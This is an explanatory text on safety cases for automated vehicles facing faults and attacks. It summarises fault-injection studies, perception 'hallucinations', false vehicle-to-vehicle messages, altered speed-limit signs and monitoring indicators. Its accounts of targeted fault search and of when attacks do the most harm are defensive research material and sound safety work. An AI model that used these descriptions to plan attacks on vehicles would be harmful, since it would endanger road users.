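A vehicle that stops in its lane depends on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision. Suppose it stops on a motorway where following drivers can first see it from 80 metres away. A driver approaching at 100 km/h who takes 2.5 seconds to react covers 69 metres before braking. Even with hard braking at 7 m/s², the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 90 km/h. The driver would need to see it from about 125 metres away to stop in time.

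Shen, Luo and colleagues accept an in-lane stop because it is safer than leaving the lane with an unreliable position, provided that following drivers keep a safe distance. That reasoning applies when the vehicle has lost its position, but a vehicle whose only problem is a speed limit sign that conflicts with its other data can drive slowly to a lay-by or a side street. Wan and colleagues identify motorway exits and the roads outside fire stations as places where a forced stop would be especially harmful. The software should therefore take account of where the vehicle would stop, and avoid railway crossings, tunnels and blind bends if the vehicle can still steer safely.

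Stopping may be reasonable for one vehicle but not for a whole fleet. A false ice warning in a shared feed, for example, could strand every vehicle at once. The operator could reduce this risk by requiring evidence from the vehicle itself, such as a low temperature or a loss of grip, before such a warning triggers an immediate stop.

Until that evidence arrives, each vehicle can slow from 80 to about 43 km/h, which offsets the longer braking distance on ice, as calculated earlier. If the warning is false, passengers lose a few minutes. If it is true and ice is outside the ODD, the vehicles still have to end their trips, but they can stop a few at a time where they won't block the road.

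## Test evidence and the claims a safety case can make

A manufacturer that has set a required response, such as staying below 43 km/h whatever a sign shows, must still demonstrate that the vehicle achieves it. Engineers often test this by fault injection, deliberately introducing a fault or error and recording how the system reacts. In a simulator, for example, they can change a stored speed limit from 40 to 60 and check whether the vehicle speeds up.

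### Random and targeted fault injection

In random injection, a computer picks the fault and its timing at random. This suits accidental faults, such as a memory bit flipped by cosmic radiation, and the results can help estimate how often such faults cause harm. In targeted injection, testers look for the faults and moments most likely to cause harm. The results are of little use for estimating how often harm would occur by chance, but they are closer to what an attacker would try to achieve.

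Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave an early demonstration of the difference. They tested two complete driving systems in simulators, NVIDIA's DriveAV on three motorway routes and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 on three urban routes. A run counted as hazardous if the vehicle came within a metre of an object in its path or left its lane.

About 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks produced no hazards. In 2,400 of them, the fault corrupted a calculation in DriveAV's graphics processors. Of these, 1.9% changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle the crashes and freezes but did not test this.

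Other injections overwrote the output of a software module, such as the distance to an obstacle. Random errors caused no hazards even when they lasted 10 to 100 camera frames, though they pushed Apollo up to 0.70 metres from the lane centre, compared with 0.34 metres in normal runs. The limit was 0.80 metres. Holding one output at a chosen harmful value for that long caused a few hazards. In one run, Apollo commanded full throttle for 30 frames and then had too little time to stop.

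Brief errors did little damage because the software recalculates its commands many times a second, and because sensor fusion and smoothing reduce the effect of a single wrong value. In most frames, the vehicle also had nothing close enough to hit.

### Searching for the worst moment

Jha and colleagues then searched for single-frame faults that would be dangerous. They defined the vehicle's safety margin as

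δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop,

where *d*_safe is the distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. The search, which they ran only on Apollo, had four steps:

1. Run each route without faults and record the software's variables in every frame.
2. Train a Bayesian network, a model of how probable each variable's values are given the variables that influence it, on normal runs and runs with random faults.
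3. For every frame and type of fault, use the network to predict the vehicle's next movement, and calculate δ.
4. Inject the faults that the model predicts to be critical into the full simulation.

With 41 types of fault and 2,400 frames, each route had 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per simulation, testing all of them for one route would take 615 days. The search selected 561 faults across the three routes in less than four hours. Simulating these took another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard, nearly always a collision with a pedestrian.

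Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speedup, but that figure compares the four hours of selection with exhaustive testing of a single route. When simulation time and all three routes are included, the speedup is about 760-fold, which is still enough to make the test practical.

The comparison with random injection is also uneven, because the random campaigns included other kinds of fault and a second driving system. The Apollo figures alone give a fairer estimate. With 460 known hazards among 295,200 possible faults, a random draw from the same list would cause a hazard about once in 640 attempts, so a team that stopped after 300 random tests would probably have found no hazards.

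All the hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 frames. In those frames, Apollo had typically just detected a pedestrian or begun to brake, or was in a bend with no car ahead to follow. The researchers modelled these faults as accidental, and someone on the pavement cannot set a vehicle's throttle. But an attacker can wait for a pedestrian to step out, so attack tests need to include those moments.

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues chose where to put the fault rather than when. They flipped two bits in one of a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and left the error there for the whole drive. They estimated each weight's importance by how much the network's accuracy depended on it. In Learning by Cheating, a research system, hazards occurred in 5.9% of runs when the weight was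 chosen at random and 14% when it was one of the 50 most important. In OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, the figures were 2.6% and 22.7%.

### False perceptions at a junction

When a test injects faults into a particular sensor or network, the result is specific to that design. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) instead altered the information that passes from perception to control. They call a false perception at this point a hallucination, whether it comes from a broken lens, a software fault or an attack.

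The simulated vehicle had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five cars that had right of way. It made 8,695 ordinary runs and 9,661 with hallucinations. About one ordinary run in 100 ended in a collision, because the simulation included normal sensor errors. Hallucinations multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 overall.

| Hallucination | Odds of a collision, compared with ordinary runs |
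|---|---|
| A real car is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 |
| Every car appears at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
| A false car appears | 2.23 |
| The information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Every car appears at the wrong distance | 1.46 (could be chance) |

The effects behind these averages vary widely. Rotating the scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while rotating it to the left had no clear effect. False information about the first car raised the odds about sixfold, but false information about the third cut them to a quarter. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, and one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. An attacker who understood the junction would rotate the scene to the right or falsify information about the first car, so the average of 3.09 understates the effect a deliberate attack could have there.

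Nascimento and colleagues also report that hallucinations reduced the smallest distance between the vehicle and other cars from 8.62 metres to 7.02 on average. This result is doubtful. In the runs labelled "permanent", the hallucination could switch on only at the start, with a probability between 1% and 50%. It would have been on in only about 18% of these runs, yet the average distance across all of them fell by 1.73 metres. For hallucinations alone to cause this, the affected runs would have had to lose an average of 9.5 metres, which is more than the original 8.62. Something else probably differed between the ordinary and altered runs.

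The collision results look more reliable because the odds did not rise when the probability was only 1% or 5%, but they come from one junction and a deliberately simple controller.

### Counting crashes when messages are false

Gaber and colleagues, whose work on false speed reports appeared earlier, built their simulation to trace a false message through to its effect on traffic. It records what the sender transmitted, which application in the receiving vehicle used the message, which speed command took effect when several applications issued conflicting ones, and how the vehicle then moved.

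The study implemented 76 attacks in nine groups and simulated one hour of traffic under each group, under all nine groups combined, and under ordinary conditions. Of the 1,870 vehicles, 150 could act on messages.

| Simulated hour | Collisions | Collisions in which a vehicle was acting on a false message |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66 | 0 |
| False speeds | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and invented vehicles | 76 | 7 |
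| Message flooding | 65 | 0 |
| All nine groups combined | 66 | 7 |

In the combined case, the total number of collisions was the same as with no attack, although seven involved a vehicle acting on false data. Encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 859. A test report that gave only the collision total would have made the attacks look harmless.

With only one run of each case, small differences between totals mean little. If collisions were independent events, chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten between two such hours. The increase of 39 for false speeds is too large to dismiss as chance. The researchers' records of individual vehicles are more useful than most of the totals because a reviewer can trace a particular false message to a particular crash.

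### From a fooled component to a dangerous vehicle

Making a sign reader report the wrong speed limit demonstrates an error, but it doesn't show that the error would make the vehicle dangerous. Jha argues in *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* that altering a detector's output for a stop sign is unlikely to cause a hazard, because tracking and other sensors can compensate and the timing has to be right.

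The Bayesian search in Apollo supports this. It never selected a wrong label from the camera alone, probably because sensor fusion would have corrected it. Wrong labels in the fused result made up 15% of the 561 faults it selected, and wrong throttle values made up 24%. Errors were more dangerous after the point where another sensor could correct them.

Counting minor errors can also exaggerate the danger. When Schmedding and colleagues corrupted OpenPilot's most important weights, the vehicle crossed a lane line in 62.5% of runs, but fewer than 1% ended in a collision. Even without faults, it crossed a line in 10% of runs. But OpenPilot's safety checks hand control back to the driver, which a driverless vehicle cannot do. Learning by Cheating has no such checks, and every hazard in its tests ended in a collision.

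A vehicle can also pass a road test for reasons that won't apply elsewhere. Suppose it drives past an altered 40 speed limit sign ten times without speeding because its map has the correct limit. Those runs are no evidence of how it would behave on the next street, where the map has no limit recorded. The test has to include the conditions that an attacker would look for.

### Known attacks and new ones

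Published attacks are not a random sample of the attacks a vehicle will meet, because the designers of new attacks can read about the defence and look for something it misses. Researchers did this when they moved cars in shared perception data by half a metre to evade checks for invented cars. If a vehicle withstands all of 20 published attacks, the result therefore does not give 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of future attacks will succeed, as it would if the 20 had been drawn at random from all the attacks the vehicle will ever meet.

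In a stronger test, an independent team gets the design of the defence and a fixed amount of time to defeat it. The manufacturer could then claim, for instance, that four specialists with full knowledge of the software tried for 60 days to make the vehicle exceed 43 km/h with a single altered sign, and failed. A more skilled team or a longer attempt might still succeed, but a reviewer can see how much effort the vehicle has withstood. The manufacturer can repeat the test after each major software update.

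### What accident-free mileage shows

Miles driven without an attack do not test resistance to attack (see the discussion of stable fault rates). They can provide evidence about ordinary vandalism if the operator also counts the altered signs that the vehicles pass. If the fleet has passed 600 vandalised speed limit signs without exceeding its speed bound, the true failure rate for such signs is probably below 0.5% (three divided by 600, at 95% confidence). Without that count, even ten million miles would not support such an estimate, because the vehicles might never have passed an altered sign.

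Mileage is also a good way to measure the drawbacks of a defence. If vehicles slow down whenever the map and a sign disagree, ordinary driving shows how often they slow down unnecessarily.

Even for accidental faults, Jha and colleagues reject a safety argument based only on distance driven. They point out that repeating the measurement after a software change could take billions of miles.

### Putting attacks into a safety case

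A safety case links its main claim to smaller claims and each of those to evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, use this structure to examine how security might affect an existing safety case, and outline a method for assessing the security risks. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, in another paper titled *Security-Informed Safety*, apply the idea to the safety demonstration of a smart device. British government guidance, NPSA's *Security-informed safety*, calls a safety case that ignores the impact of security "incomplete and unconvincing".

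Under a malicious fault model, assessors of an automated vehicle's safety case ask whether each piece of evidence would still hold if someone were trying to defeat it. A claim that the map corrects misread signs may depend on the map and the sign recognition failing independently, but an attacker can make both fail together. A claim that the software passed its tests is useful only if nobody can change the software afterwards.

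University of York's *1.4 Impact of security on safety* gives the example of a test vehicle that could be made to hit an obstacle its lidar has detected if someone sends false data to the part of the planner that sets the target speed. The evidence that the lidar works would still be correct, but the vehicle would crash anyway. False data could also trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

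### A safety-case fragment for an altered sign

The earlier example of a 40 km/h sign altered to read 60 can serve as a fragment of a safety case. The main claim is that no single false speed limit sign causes the vehicle to exceed 43 km/h on streets with a 40 km/h limit where children cross.

The fragment assumes an attacker who knows how the software works and can put up any sign on any street at any time. It also assumes that the attacker has not changed the map or tampered with the vehicle. Other parts of the safety case must cover those attacks. Four sub-claims support the main claim.

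| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Bound:** whatever limit the sign reader reports, the vehicle stays at or below 43 km/h unless a second source confirms a higher limit | Simulations with every possible limit at every sign position, and track tests with real signs | The simulator may be wrong, and some streets have no second source |
| **Separate sources:** the second source does not take its limit from the same sign | An audit of the map supplier's data | The supplier may change its methods |
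| **Detection:** the ADS recognises at least 99% of a stated list of alterations as suspicious before it passes the sign | 299 varied trials without a miss | Alterations that are not on the list |
| **Monitoring:** if a new alteration makes vehicles exceed the bound, the operator learns of it within seven days | Drills with test signs, and checks of the vehicles' records | Streets with few fleet vehicles, and events that the vehicles do not record |

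The bound is the most valuable of the four because it does not depend on how the attacker alters the sign. People can alter a sign in endless ways, but a conventional sign reader can report only a dozen or so speed limits. Testing 12 limits at each of 5,000 sign positions takes 60,000 simulations. If each takes one minute, 100 computers could run them all in ten hours.

The same approach would not work for a vehicle controlled by a vision-language model, which may act on any sentence it reads. On streets where the vehicle has no second source and has to choose its speed from parked cars and the view of the pavement, there is also no simple list to check. The manufacturer would need to test those streets separately or leave them out of the ODD.

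The claim that the map and the camera are separate sources can easily become false. A map supplier might start updating its speed limits from the cameras of passing vehicles. If enough cameras read the altered sign as 60, the map would change to 60 and then confirm the false reading.

Passing 299 independent detection trials without a miss supports, with about 95% confidence, the claim that a system recognises more than 99% of the alterations. A system that recognised only 99% would pass all 299 with probability 0.99^299, or just under 5%. Driving past one sign 299 times on the same afternoon would provide much weaker evidence, because the trials would share the same light, angle and print.

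One run in which a false sign takes the vehicle to 50 km/h refutes the fragment's main claim, and one missed test sign shows that monitoring needs attention. If a manufacturer replaced the whole fragment with the sentence "Attacks on speed limit signs are improbable," a reviewer would have no practical way to test it, because a year without incidents could mean that it is true or that nobody has tried an attack yet.

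### How quickly monitoring finds a new attack

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) proposes attaching safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Evidence supports a claim before deployment, while an indicator warns that the claim may be false. Some indicators record harm or near misses, and others measure possible early signs of trouble, such as perception failures.

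For the altered sign, records of disagreements between signs and the map could serve as an early indicator, and records of vehicles exceeding 43 km/h as a more serious one. Wagner and Carlan say violations during operation should trigger a response, which might include grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause.

The time to notice a new attack depends on fleet traffic. Suppose a fleet vehicle that passes the altered sign produces a usable record 20% of the time. If two fleet vehicles pass each day, the chance of at least one record within a week is 1 − 0.8^14, or about 96%. With one vehicle a day, it falls to 79%. A seven-day claim must therefore state a minimum amount of fleet traffic, and the seven days must include the time staff need to examine the record.

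Some attacks will leave no obvious record. If the map has no speed limit for the street, the vehicle cannot detect a disagreement with the sign and may log an ordinary drive at 60. To find such attacks, the operator could send people to inspect a sample of signs or compare the fleet's speeds with those of local drivers. Monitoring shortens the time during which an attack can succeed, but it may not protect the first person who steps out in front of the vehicle.

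### Can such a case ever be complete?

A sceptic can object that a safety case that includes attackers can never be finished, because no list of attacks is complete. A reviewer can always think of another way to deceive the vehicle, and the manufacturer cannot test it against methods that nobody has invented.

A safety case can address the possible errors in an input instead of listing the attacks that could cause them. If the planner is safe for every value that the sign reader can report, the team does not need to know how a future attacker will produce a false one. This works for a single input with few possible values, but less well for a point cloud, which can be wrong in far more ways, or when an attacker falsifies several inputs together.

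A second reply is that ordinary safety cases are never finished either. Wagner and Carlan describe their arguments as usually inductive, meaning the evidence supports the conclusion without proving it. They also note that a sound argument can become unsound as roads and traffic change. Their answer is a "live" safety case that the manufacturer reviews whenever the vehicle or the evidence changes. But attackers search for gaps in the vehicle's defences, whereas unknown weather or traffic conditions expose them only by chance. A live safety case against attacks therefore also needs people who look for new attack methods before somebody uses them.

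The objection defeats any claim that the vehicle is safe against all attacks, but not a claim that holds under stated assumptions, such as one false sign and a correct map. The regulator then has to decide whether the risk from attacks outside those assumptions is acceptable, and can ask for the safety case again when the assumptions change.

### What developers have published about interference

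Developers have published mostly the structure of their safety arguments, so outsiders can examine the claims but not the evidence. According to Wagner and Carlan, Uber's self-driving division was the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars, and the lorry developer Aurora adopted its framework after buying the division in 2021.

Aurora has published the first four levels of its safety case argument. One of its five main claims is that the vehicle is "resilient to reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events". Whether an altered sign falls under this claim depends on what counts as misuse. ISO 21448 excludes intent to cause harm from its definition of misuse, so an engineer who applied that definition could exclude attacks from the claim.

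Waymo's framework aims to demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk and distinguishes architectural, behavioural and operational hazards. In Wagner and Carlan's summary, "secure" describes the hardware platform, while driving behaviour has to be "safe and responsible". An altered sign affects driving behaviour even if the hardware is secure, so a security argument limited to the platform would not cover it.

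Zenzic, a British organisation, has published a more explicit framework for vehicle trials, which includes a separate argument about security threats involving physical access or electronic communications. That wording clearly covers someone who tampers with the vehicle or its messages, but it is less clear whether it covers someone who only repaints a sign.

The framework by Wagner and Carlan requires developers to identify hazards and monitor vehicles in service, but it does not yet cover security, which they plan to add. A manufacturer using the 2024 version could therefore include misread signs in its hazard analysis, but would have to write its own assumptions about the attacker.
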